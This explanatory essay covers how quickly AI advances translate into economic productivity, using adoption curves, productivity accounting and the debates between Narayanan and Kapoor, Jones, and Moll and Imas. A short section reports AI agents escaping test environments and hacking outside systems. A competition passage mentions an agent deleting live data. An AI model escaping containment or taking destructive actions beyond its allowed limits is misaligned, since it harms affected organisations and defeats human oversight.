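# How quickly AI breakthroughs reach the economy: diffusion lags and the reliability of three-to-five-year forecasts

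## From a research result to a change in the economy

In economics, diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work, organisation and rules that make the technology useful. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide, productive use. This lag is usually long, and electricity and computers each took decades to have their full effect. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now solve research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but official statistics still show only small effects on productivity. Anyone planning for 2029 or 2031 has to guess how much of that research ability the economy will be using by then.

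On September 8, 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites this solution but describes AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth so far as small.

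### What the two results show

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents (programs that work through long tasks on their own, with tools) found a proof of this 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

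An AI system can settle a very hard question if someone has stated the question exactly and a computer can check the answer. The system had help from OpenAI's staff, who chose the problem, gave different versions of it to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems when a related result looked promising, and passed the best ideas from group to group. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the method also draws heavily on work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It cites an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars, and notes that the result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations assume a perfectly continuous substance.

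This makes the proof a good example of a demonstration, a result showing that an AI system can do something once or under test conditions, whatever its cost or reliability in ordinary use. People disagree about how much such a demonstration implies about other work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) grants that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics where answers are easy to verify, and that there is little evidence of AI asking deep new questions. But Patel argues that if AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, much other well-defined work, including AI research, may not need it either.

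The Federal Reserve paper has different limits. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, on data that reflect firms' use of older models. They expect large and lasting productivity effects in time. A small effect up to mid-2026 is therefore equally compatible with a large effect by 2031 and a continued small one. More recent figures would not have captured the proof itself either, since a theorem that anyone can read for free has no price and adds nothing to measured output.

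### Invention, product, adoption, diffusion

Several stages separate a demonstration from an economic effect. Arnulf Grübler's *Time for a Change* follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion, and illustrates them with nuclear power. The invention came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that people could control a chain reaction. The innovation, or product, followed sixteen years later, when the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating power commercially. Diffusion came next, and some forty years later more than a hundred reactors were supplying about 20% of American electricity.

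In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same scheme to AI and add adoption as a further stage. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates their argument with an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms take up the tool.

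Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to start using a technology. Intensity of use is how much of their work they do with it. A law firm that buys a research tool and opens it twice a month has adopted it, but its output will hardly change. The decision to adopt can also depend on things other than what the technology can do. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, other mathematicians who had been using OpenAI's tools on related problems questioned whether their work had leaked into the result. OpenAI denies that it had. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use the big laboratories' tools on unpublished discoveries.

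Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan matches invention with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), products with "uplift" studies (which measure how much better people work with AI than without it), adoption with surveys, and diffusion with economic indicators. Much confusion comes from treating a measure of one stage as a measure of a later one.

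AI also has a wider range of uses than most inventions. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, and Carollo and colleagues judge that AI appears to do all three. Such technologies tend to need a lot of complementary investment in training, software, data and reorganisation before they pay off.

### Two measures of productivity

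Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that remains after one has subtracted the contributions of more labour and more capital. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two fit together as follows:

growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Suppose capital earns a third of all income, capital per hour grows by 3% in a year, and output per hour grows by 2%. The extra capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth in output per hour (a third of 3%), and TFP accounts for the other.

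The difference between labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) matters for AI because a country can raise its labour productivity just by building more machines and data centres. IP Carrier's *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) cites figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco showing that the US economy grew by about 2.5% a year over three years while employment growth slowed to almost nothing. Output per worker must therefore have risen, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether TFP rose too, meaning that workers and firms also got better at using what they had.

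Complementary investment distorts measured productivity. A firm that spends a year retraining its staff and rebuilding its software pays for many hours of work, but statisticians don't count most of the resulting improvement in how the firm is organised as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later it is too high, because the reorganised firm produces more without apparent new investment. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

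### The adoption curve

Adoption tends to follow an S shape, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. The usual formula for it is the logistic function,

f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))),

where f is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year t, t0 is the year in which half of them have, and r sets the speed.

The standard measure of duration is the time from 10% to 90%. At 10%, exp(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, so t = t0 − ln(9)/r. At 90%, it equals 1/9, so t = t0 + ln(9)/r. The difference is 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.4/r. The climb from 1% to 50% takes slightly longer, about 4.6/r, and the technology still looks marginal for most of that time.

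Grübler found that going from 10% to 90% took 31 years for the American canal network and 12 years for the replacement of horses by cars. These times correspond to growth rates (r) of about 0.14 and 0.37. The table shows how many percentage points adoption rises in five years at rates close to these and at a much higher one.

| Time from 10% to 90% | r | Five years starting at 1% | Five years starting at 10% | Five years around the midpoint |
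|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.15 | +1 point | +9 points | +18 points |
| 12 years | 0.37 | +5 points | +31 points | +43 points |
| 5 years | 0.88 | +44 points | +80 points | +80 points |

On the 30-year curve, adoption rises about seventeen times as much in five years at the midpoint as it does in the five years after it reaches 1%. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast AI is spreading and where it is on the curve now.

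Its position on the S curve is hard to establish, because the bottom of the curve looks almost the same as exponential growth. Early data fit a technology that will soon stall at a tenth of the population about as well as one that will reach everybody. The position also depends on what is measured. In the slides, Narayanan compares the 40% of US adults who were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) with the share of working hours in which they used it, which was only 0.5% to 3.5%. By these figures, which date from 2025 or before, generative AI was near the middle of the curve for number of users and near the bottom for hours of use.

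### From use to output

An invented example connects the two curves to productivity. Half of all workers use AI. They use it for 10% of their working hours, and it saves them a quarter of the time they would otherwise have spent on that work. Multiplying the three,

0.5 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0125,

gives a saving of 1.25% of all hours. If people fill the free time with equally valuable work, output per hour rises by a little under 1.3%. Narayanan's estimate has the same structure: a quarter saved on 0.5% to 3.5% of hours comes to a gain in labour productivity of between 0.125% and 0.875%.

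The three factors multiply, so their proportional growth determines how fast their product grows. The share of workers can at most double, from half to all of them. The time saved can at most quadruple, and only if AI does the work with no human time. The share of hours could in principle rise tenfold, from 10%. It is also likely to grow fastest proportionally, because a factor f on a logistic curve has a proportional growth rate of r(1 − f). At the same r, a factor at 10% grows nearly twice as fast as one at 50%.

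If every worker took up AI over five years and nothing else changed, the time saved would reach 2.5% of hours and add about a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. If existing users instead went from using AI for 10% of their hours to 40%, the time saved would reach 5% and add nearly 0.8 points a year. Surveys that measure only whether people use AI would miss this second change. There seems to be plenty of room for heavier use, since Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describe adoption as already widespread but shallow.

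The multiplication can overstate or understate the gain. People probably start with the tasks that suit AI best, so AI may save less time on later ones. If the example's users raised their AI use from 10% to 30% of their hours but saved only a tenth of the time on the additional hours, the total saving would be 2.25% of all hours, against 3.75% at the old rate. Freed time may also not raise output if a bottleneck task that is not automated limits the whole process. For example, a hospital that writes its letters in half the time performs no more operations if it has the same number of surgeons. But a count of saved hours misses new products and work that nobody would have done without AI. This omission could be serious, because the executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues attributed their gains mainly to innovation and demand, and less to cutting costs.

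### What makes a forecast reliable

A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning the outcome. (This is unrelated to an AI model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can finish.) A longer horizon gives a mistake more time to grow. Suppose a technology has reached 1% of its eventual users and is on the 30-year curve, but a forecaster believes it is on the 12-year curve. After one year the forecast is too high by 0.3 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The error grows to about 4 points after five years and 24 after ten.

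Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can be calibrated without being very accurate. Suppose that three out of ten events happen. Anna gave each event a 30% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated, though she could not tell one event from another. Ben gave 90% to the three that happened and 10% to the rest, so his forecasts were a little too cautious but far more useful. The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Anna scores 0.21 and Ben scores 0.01.

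Judging how reliable forecasts are requires many resolved forecasts, and very few long-range forecasts of economic transformation have resolved. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and four others bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, on terms set out in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Those who expect such growth staked $60,000 against $240,000, so they break even on average if its probability is 20%. The bet may take more than seven years to resolve, and a single outcome will provide very little evidence about whether 20% was the right probability.

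### Four views of the delay

People who accept both the Navier–Stokes proof and the productivity figures still disagree about how AI research results come to affect the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think the economic effects of AI will take decades, however quickly its methods improve, because organisations and institutions can change only so fast. Economists such as Charles Jones, whose calculations Conversable Economist (2026) summarises, expect the parts of the economy that AI has not automated to limit overall growth. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called slow diffusion an excuse for abilities the models still lacked, since firms hire capable new people all the time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology,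 though not instantly.

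## The view that organisations and institutions will keep the pace slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, even though both changed society enormously. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because invention, product development, adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limit, and faster invention does little to raise the other three limits.

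They think invention has limits too, though the economic argument doesn't depend on this. AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. The essay cites an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

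### From model to product

A developer can now build a translation tool on a large language model with little effort, and the game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. This kind of learning works where mistakes are harmless. Mistakes on a road or in a hospital can kill people, so developers have to try a system on a small scale, collect data and fix what went wrong before they widen the trial. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop this way.

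Much of what an AI system would need to learn isn't written down. An insurer's staff may know how to handle an odd claim that no manual covers, and an outside developer can learn this only by working with them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the learning to happen sector by sector, and for complex tasks firm by firm. Privacy concerns and rules on sharing data, for example in healthcare, make it harder for developers to pool the results. New knowledge about people, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, may require experiments on people, and societies limit the speed of such experiments.

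Reliability is another obstacle between a model and a useful product. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called it the concern that people cite most. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time may succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably at any of them. A firm could let the first kind of agent do the tasks it is good at unsupervised, but would have to check everything the second kind did. None of the benchmarks Narayanan's team examined distinguishes between the two.

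The team therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy. It tested whether agents gave consistent results, still worked after small changes in their surroundings, could detect whether they had succeeded, and failed in ways people could undo. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues ask developers to adopt such measurements.

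This is good evidence of a delay, but unreliability is a fault in the models, not in the organisations that hesitate to use them. If AI companies fixed it by 2028, the argument for a slow pace would depend only on the human and legal limits.

### Habits, organisations and law

Narayanan's favourite example of slow habits is the slow uptake of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In 2025, about a year after the first ones came out, he told the technology publisher O'Reilly that hardly anyone used them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. Narayanan concludes that what people can do with AI depends less on the newest model than on how fast they learn new ways of working.

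The example is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) themselves report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses the right model automatically. OpenAI had been leaving that choice to users, and a single release removed the obstacle without requiring them to learn anything. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly count this as a success of product design, but it also means that some barriers that look like human habit can disappear in weeks.

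Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive on why AI seems to be spreading faster than it is. People who went online in the 1990s usually had years to get used to the idea, while computers became cheaper and they tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. A new AI ability reaches every user of a chatbot on the same day, and each of them has to decide at once whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it has made diffusion feel dramatically faster, because people notice each decision, even though they mostly decide against using the new ability.

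Professions where mistakes are dangerous have further reasons to go slowly. Doctors can face malpractice suits, and they must follow professional codes and rules on medical devices. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now two years old, so they are better evidence of how doctors approach a new tool than of how many use it today.

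Organisations and laws change more slowly still. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their factories around it. Narayanan imagines a similar change in business software. Software companies now write a program once and sell it to thousands of clients, who adjust their work to fit it. If AI could write complex software from a description, it would make more sense to write a different program for each client. Software companies would then need a new business model, and their clients would need new ways of working. Narayanan expects this to take decades, almost regardless of how good the models get.

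Individual habits change at a fairly predictable rate, but institutions may not change at all, even when everyone can see the drawbacks of staying the same. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

### Why benchmarks say little about the economy

GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence of whether AI can practise law. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and does little to test the practical skills that are hard to measure on paper.

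A better exam would only partly solve the problem, because the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble what professionals do all day. A system that sorts legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a correct answer. Preparing a court filing involves judgments about strategy on which good lawyers disagree, so nobody can grade it automatically, yet automating it would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. In programming, AI did very well on self-contained problems, but its effect on real software projects looked modest in early 2025. Scores can therefore rise quickly without much change in the work that determines output.

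Forecasts can also reveal little about the economy, even when they are correct. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

The Navier–Stokes proof is an extreme case of a task that is easy to check, but using the result is harder. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have gained little understanding from its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Narayanan had predicted in July that science would need people who specialise in recovering such understanding from AI solutions. But NPR's report came only two weeks after the proof,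 so it can't show that recovering this understanding will take long.

The gap between tests and work may also narrow as the tests improve. Narayanan's own team has had agents build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store, which is much closer to a paid job than an exam is. If agents do well on many such tests, their scores will be harder to dismiss as irrelevant to the economy.

### What the thesis does and does not claim

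Interest in the essay grew after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis predicts slow effects even if AI improves fast, so they said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough announced the next day would be evidence for or against it. They wrote this a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, and can accept the proof without changing their minds.

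They also do not claim that the effects will be small or easy to foresee. They concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, since readers took "normal" to mean mundane. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about the word. They think the social effects of AI in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even considering only the spread of abilities that existed in 2025. For instance, few people expected users to become attached to AI companions, while the election manipulation that many expected did not happen.

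But when the *AI 2027* team, which had published a scenario of imminent superintelligence, asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. The two answers are compatible if the first is about which social changes appear and the second is about how large the overall change is. Together they give someone planning for 2030 a firm view of the pace but almost no detail about what will change.

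Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as a causal claim that a long chain of steps connects a new AI ability to its effect on society. Many of the limits along the way lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim that is "almost tautological" to many readers.

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan repeats the argument with a qualification. He says the framework holds unless some discontinuity makes future effects unlike past ones. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He doubts that even this would put everyone out of work, because an AI that can improve itself need not think like a human, surpass humans at everything or transform the economy. A superhuman medical researcher would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can involve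 thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. He and his co-author are not entirely confident about this. They wrote in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The keynote also claims that existing models are good enough to transform the economy. Even if progress on models stopped, people would gradually remove the barriers to using them over perhaps a couple of decades.

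In the keynote, Narayanan accepted that AI might have had a few creative successes in narrow areas of mathematics, but thought language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came two months later, makes this judgment look too confident, though it doesn't settle the matter because it built on a method that people had developed. The estimate of a couple of decades doesn't depend on that judgment. In October, The Ezra Klein Show invited Narayanan to explain why past technologies are still a good guide to AI (*Intelligence Isn’t Power*, 2026).

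### AI that does its own integration work

Connecting a model to a firm's computers, finding out what employees know and redesigning procedures are all mental work that a sufficiently able AI could do, so the lag would shrink as AI improved. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) reports having heard no reason why AI could not do any given human task, including managing other AIs. Where AI lacks a skill, companies could pay people to be recorded doing the work and train the next model on the recordings. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that a superhuman AI programmer would have general skills and need little practical feedback to advance in other fields.

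Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining barriers are outside the AI model. Regulations forbid some uses, someone has to be accountable for mistakes, and patients in a clinical trial do not recover faster when the researcher is more intelligent. Even in software, where agents have spread fastest, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. Engineers still have to find out what customers need and understand the code well enough to take responsibility for it.

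This reply works for regulation, liability and physical trials, but is much less convincing for two other barriers on Narayanan's list: integrating AI with existing systems, and the knowledge that professionals have never written down. People now do much of the work of overcoming these two barriers, but it consists of tasks, and AI companies are trying to make their models better at tasks. For example, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the machinery maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. If agents could do these engineers' jobs, firms could adopt AI without waiting for scarce specialists, and a large part of the lag might disappear.

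### Competition

Competition might shorten the lag even if every existing firm changes slowly. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, and if that lets it charge much less, it will take customers from its rivals.

Narayanan has noticed firms that rushed to automate with agents and then ran into problems, including legal liability when an agent deleted live data. Being first is not an advantage if the technology isn't ready. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that competition can speed up the use of AI without raising output. If AI makes lawsuits cheaper to file, people file more of them and the other side needs more lawyers. Every law firm may have to adopt AI to keep up, and society may get no more justice than before.

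In a lawsuit, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, but a firm that uses AI to do bookkeeping at half the price leaves its customers better off. Competition should therefore shorten the lag most in lightly regulated services that firms can deliver by computer, and less where a newcomer needs a licence, a hospital or a factory.

### The security incidents of 2026

AI agents have also caused problems without organisations having to reorganise first. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These cases may seem to show that AI is not a normal technology.

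In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but thought its dangers made it abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor had replied to him earlier in the year in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They answered that the argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, whereas attackers do not need to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In their view, how much harm attackers do depends on whether AI helps them more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

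The incidents do not undermine the economic argument, because an agent breaking into a company's network does not show that the company can reorganise itself around agents. Such incidents may well make companies more cautious. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. That part of their thesis needs revision, because an agent that escapes from a test and attacks an outside system does harm before anyone has deployed it.

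### What would count against the thesis by 2031

A nearly tautological claim is hard to refute. If AI doubled output by 2030, a defender could say that the steps between ability and economic effect were real but had turned out to be quick. The original essay does make some riskier predictions, for example that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human performance depends more on training and tools than on biology. But that dispute is about what AI can do, and resolving it would not settle how fast the economy will change.

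The estimate of decades is easier to test. Suppose people start by using generative AI in 3.5% of working hours, the top of Narayanan's range, and this share follows a logistic curve towards 100%, taking 20 years to go from 10% to 90%. The share would then reach about 10% after the first five years. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over that period. If the share instead reached 35% in five years, the climb from 10% to 90% would take about eight years, and AI would add about 1.7 points a year. Sustained extra growth of that size, traceable to AI, would be strong evidence against the thesis.

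Heavy use of generative AI would not be enough to undermine the thesis that institutions will keep the pace slow. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will eventually be involved in most knowledge work, as the internet is now, and notes that the internet had only small effects on productivity. The thesis would be seriously weakened if output also rose quickly, especially in hospitals, courts and other places with strict rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect sectors to change at different times, so a simultaneous jump in output across many of them soon after a new model's release would be particularly strong evidence against their view.

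Slow growth until 2031 would give this view only limited support, because people who blame missing abilities or unautomated tasks for the delay would also have expected it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing when agents became good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing agents, into a warning system that detects when agents can do work that would transform a field. Suppose agents could draft legal documents as reliably as a good lawyer. If law firms then produced far more per hour within two years, organisational barriers would have been minor. If firms were still working much as before after five years, missing abilities could no longer explain the delay.

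## The view that the unautomated parts of the economy will limit growth

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to the time people and institutions need to change. Some economists expect moderate growth even if firms adopt AI quickly, because output would then depend on the work AI still can't do. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas made this case in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the day after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. They are "extremely bullish" on AI and believe an explosion in its abilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, more than twice the usual American rate.

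Most of their opponents work in the AI industry. Amodei has said that AI could push annual growth to 10–15%, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that it could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, though two doublings in a decade would require only about 15% a year.

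### Levels before growth rates

Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that grows at a rate g for n years becomes (1 + g)^n times as large. At 2% a year, it is 35% larger after 15 years. Doubling in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6%. At 16.6% a year, the economy would be a hundred times as large after 30 years.

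Growth is also unlikely to jump to its new rate at once. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, the economy would have to grow 6.1% a year for the next ten to double by year 15. Faster growth would make a smaller but still large difference by 2031. Five years at 4.5% would make the economy 25% larger, compared with 10% at the usual 2%.

This exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible. Few Americans in 1870 would have believed that their descendants would be about twenty times as rich, but growth of 2% a year was enough to make them so.

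### How one slow task limits the rest

Suppose that making a product takes two tasks, that each takes half of the workers' time, and that every unit needs both. AI then does one of them instantly and for free. The workers can spend all their time on the other task, so output doubles. It can't rise further, however good the AI becomes at the task it already does. If AI does a share s of the work in this way, output can rise to at most

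1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. Most of the gain comes before AI is perfect. An AI that did half the work only five times as fast would already raise output by 67%.

This calculation assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. A hospital's clerks can't become surgeons in a year. If nobody moves, the gain depends on how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below one, the tasks complement each other, and even an infinite amount of some of them leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. In a simple version of their production formula, with equally important tasks and fixed amounts of the remaining ones, unlimited output from a share s of the tasks multiplies total output by

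(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The table uses σ = 0.2 for the case in which nobody moves.

| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output if freed workers move | Yearly growth over 15 years | Output if nobody moves | Yearly growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 1.19 times | 1.2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 1.78 times | 3.9% |
| 99% | 100 times | 35.9% | 3.16 times | 8.0% |

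Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI that replaced all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. This matches the 50% row of the no-movement case. If software became free, GDP would rise much less, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy.

The table also contains the best argument against expecting moderate growth. When workers can move to the remaining tasks, raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten, as much as automating the first 90% did. Anyone who expects AI and robots to do nearly everything should therefore expect enormous growth. Bottlenecks can also disappear when a process is redesigned, as when online shops removed the sales assistant's task.

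Jones accepts most of this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links have gone, and that this delays the large gains. His simulations with Christopher Tonetti show how much the delay depends on the speed of automation. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. (No real economy can do this, so the date really marks where the model stops being usable.)

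Both simulations base their speed of automation on the past, but people disagree about whether AI will automate work faster than earlier machines did. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog, objects that growth reaches only 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier. The historical speeds are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks machines had taken over in each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call "heroic".

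### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas think growth can reach double digits only if five conditions all hold. AI must automate work quickly and throughout the economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things it automates. Someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI must automate research and so make technology improve explosively.

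The spending condition is the least obvious. When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but they often still spend less on it in total. Suppose an automated good takes half of all spending and its price falls by 90% relative to everything else. With σ = 0.5, its share of spending drops to 24%, and after another 90% fall in price it drops to 9%. Each further improvement therefore affects a smaller part of the economy. Jones gives the example of computers. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

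Tyler Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) draws on the same mechanism, which economists call cost disease, where slow sectors take up a growing share of the economy because the fast ones become cheap. He expects many of the slow sectors, which are often run or subsidised by governments, to use AI badly. He also thinks that slow drug approval would limit the gains from faster discovery, much as Narayanan argues about clinical trials. Cowen estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, but he called this "very much a guess", and the number doesn't follow from his argument.

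Carl Benedikt Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) argues that checking is the bottleneck. It describes a "verification tax" on work for which someone is accountable, because AI can make convincing mistakes. Suppose a lawyer spends three hours drafting a document and one hour checking it. If AI drafts it instantly and checking still takes an hour, the lawyer can produce four times as many documents. But if the AI's draft takes three hours to check, output rises by only a third.

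Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised productivity in customer support by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers were about 19% slower with AI. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current agents. People also spend little time checking AI output when a computer can check it, as with the Navier–Stokes proof.

It is less clear that a lack of buyers would hold growth back. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, published in the same newsletter as Moll and Imas's essay, discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass production must decline if automation deprives workers of the income to buy its products. But the owners of AI would also receive income, which they could spend or invest in more machines. Growth would suffer if they did neither. The weak-links argument applies more directly to cyberattacks.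 If every part of the economy needs the financial system, as Jones argues, one successful attack on it could do great damage.

Moll and Imas add that GDP may not capture everything people gain from AI. A treatment that gave people ten more years of healthy life could matter more to them than faster growth, even if it added little to measured output.

### Two forecasts from 2024

The economists Daron Acemoglu, and Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, used the same formula in 2024 to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for 4% of the economy's costs and AI makes them a quarter cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 1% less input (4% × 25%), or about 1% more output with the same input. Adding up these savings across all tasks gives

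TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving,

where the share is the tasks' share of total costs. The formula is a good approximation for small changes, but large ones also shift spending from one task to another.

The share affected is calculated by multiplying three factors: the share of GDP in tasks that AI could do, the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, and an adjustment for the fact that AI saves labour but not the other costs of a task. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs.

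| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

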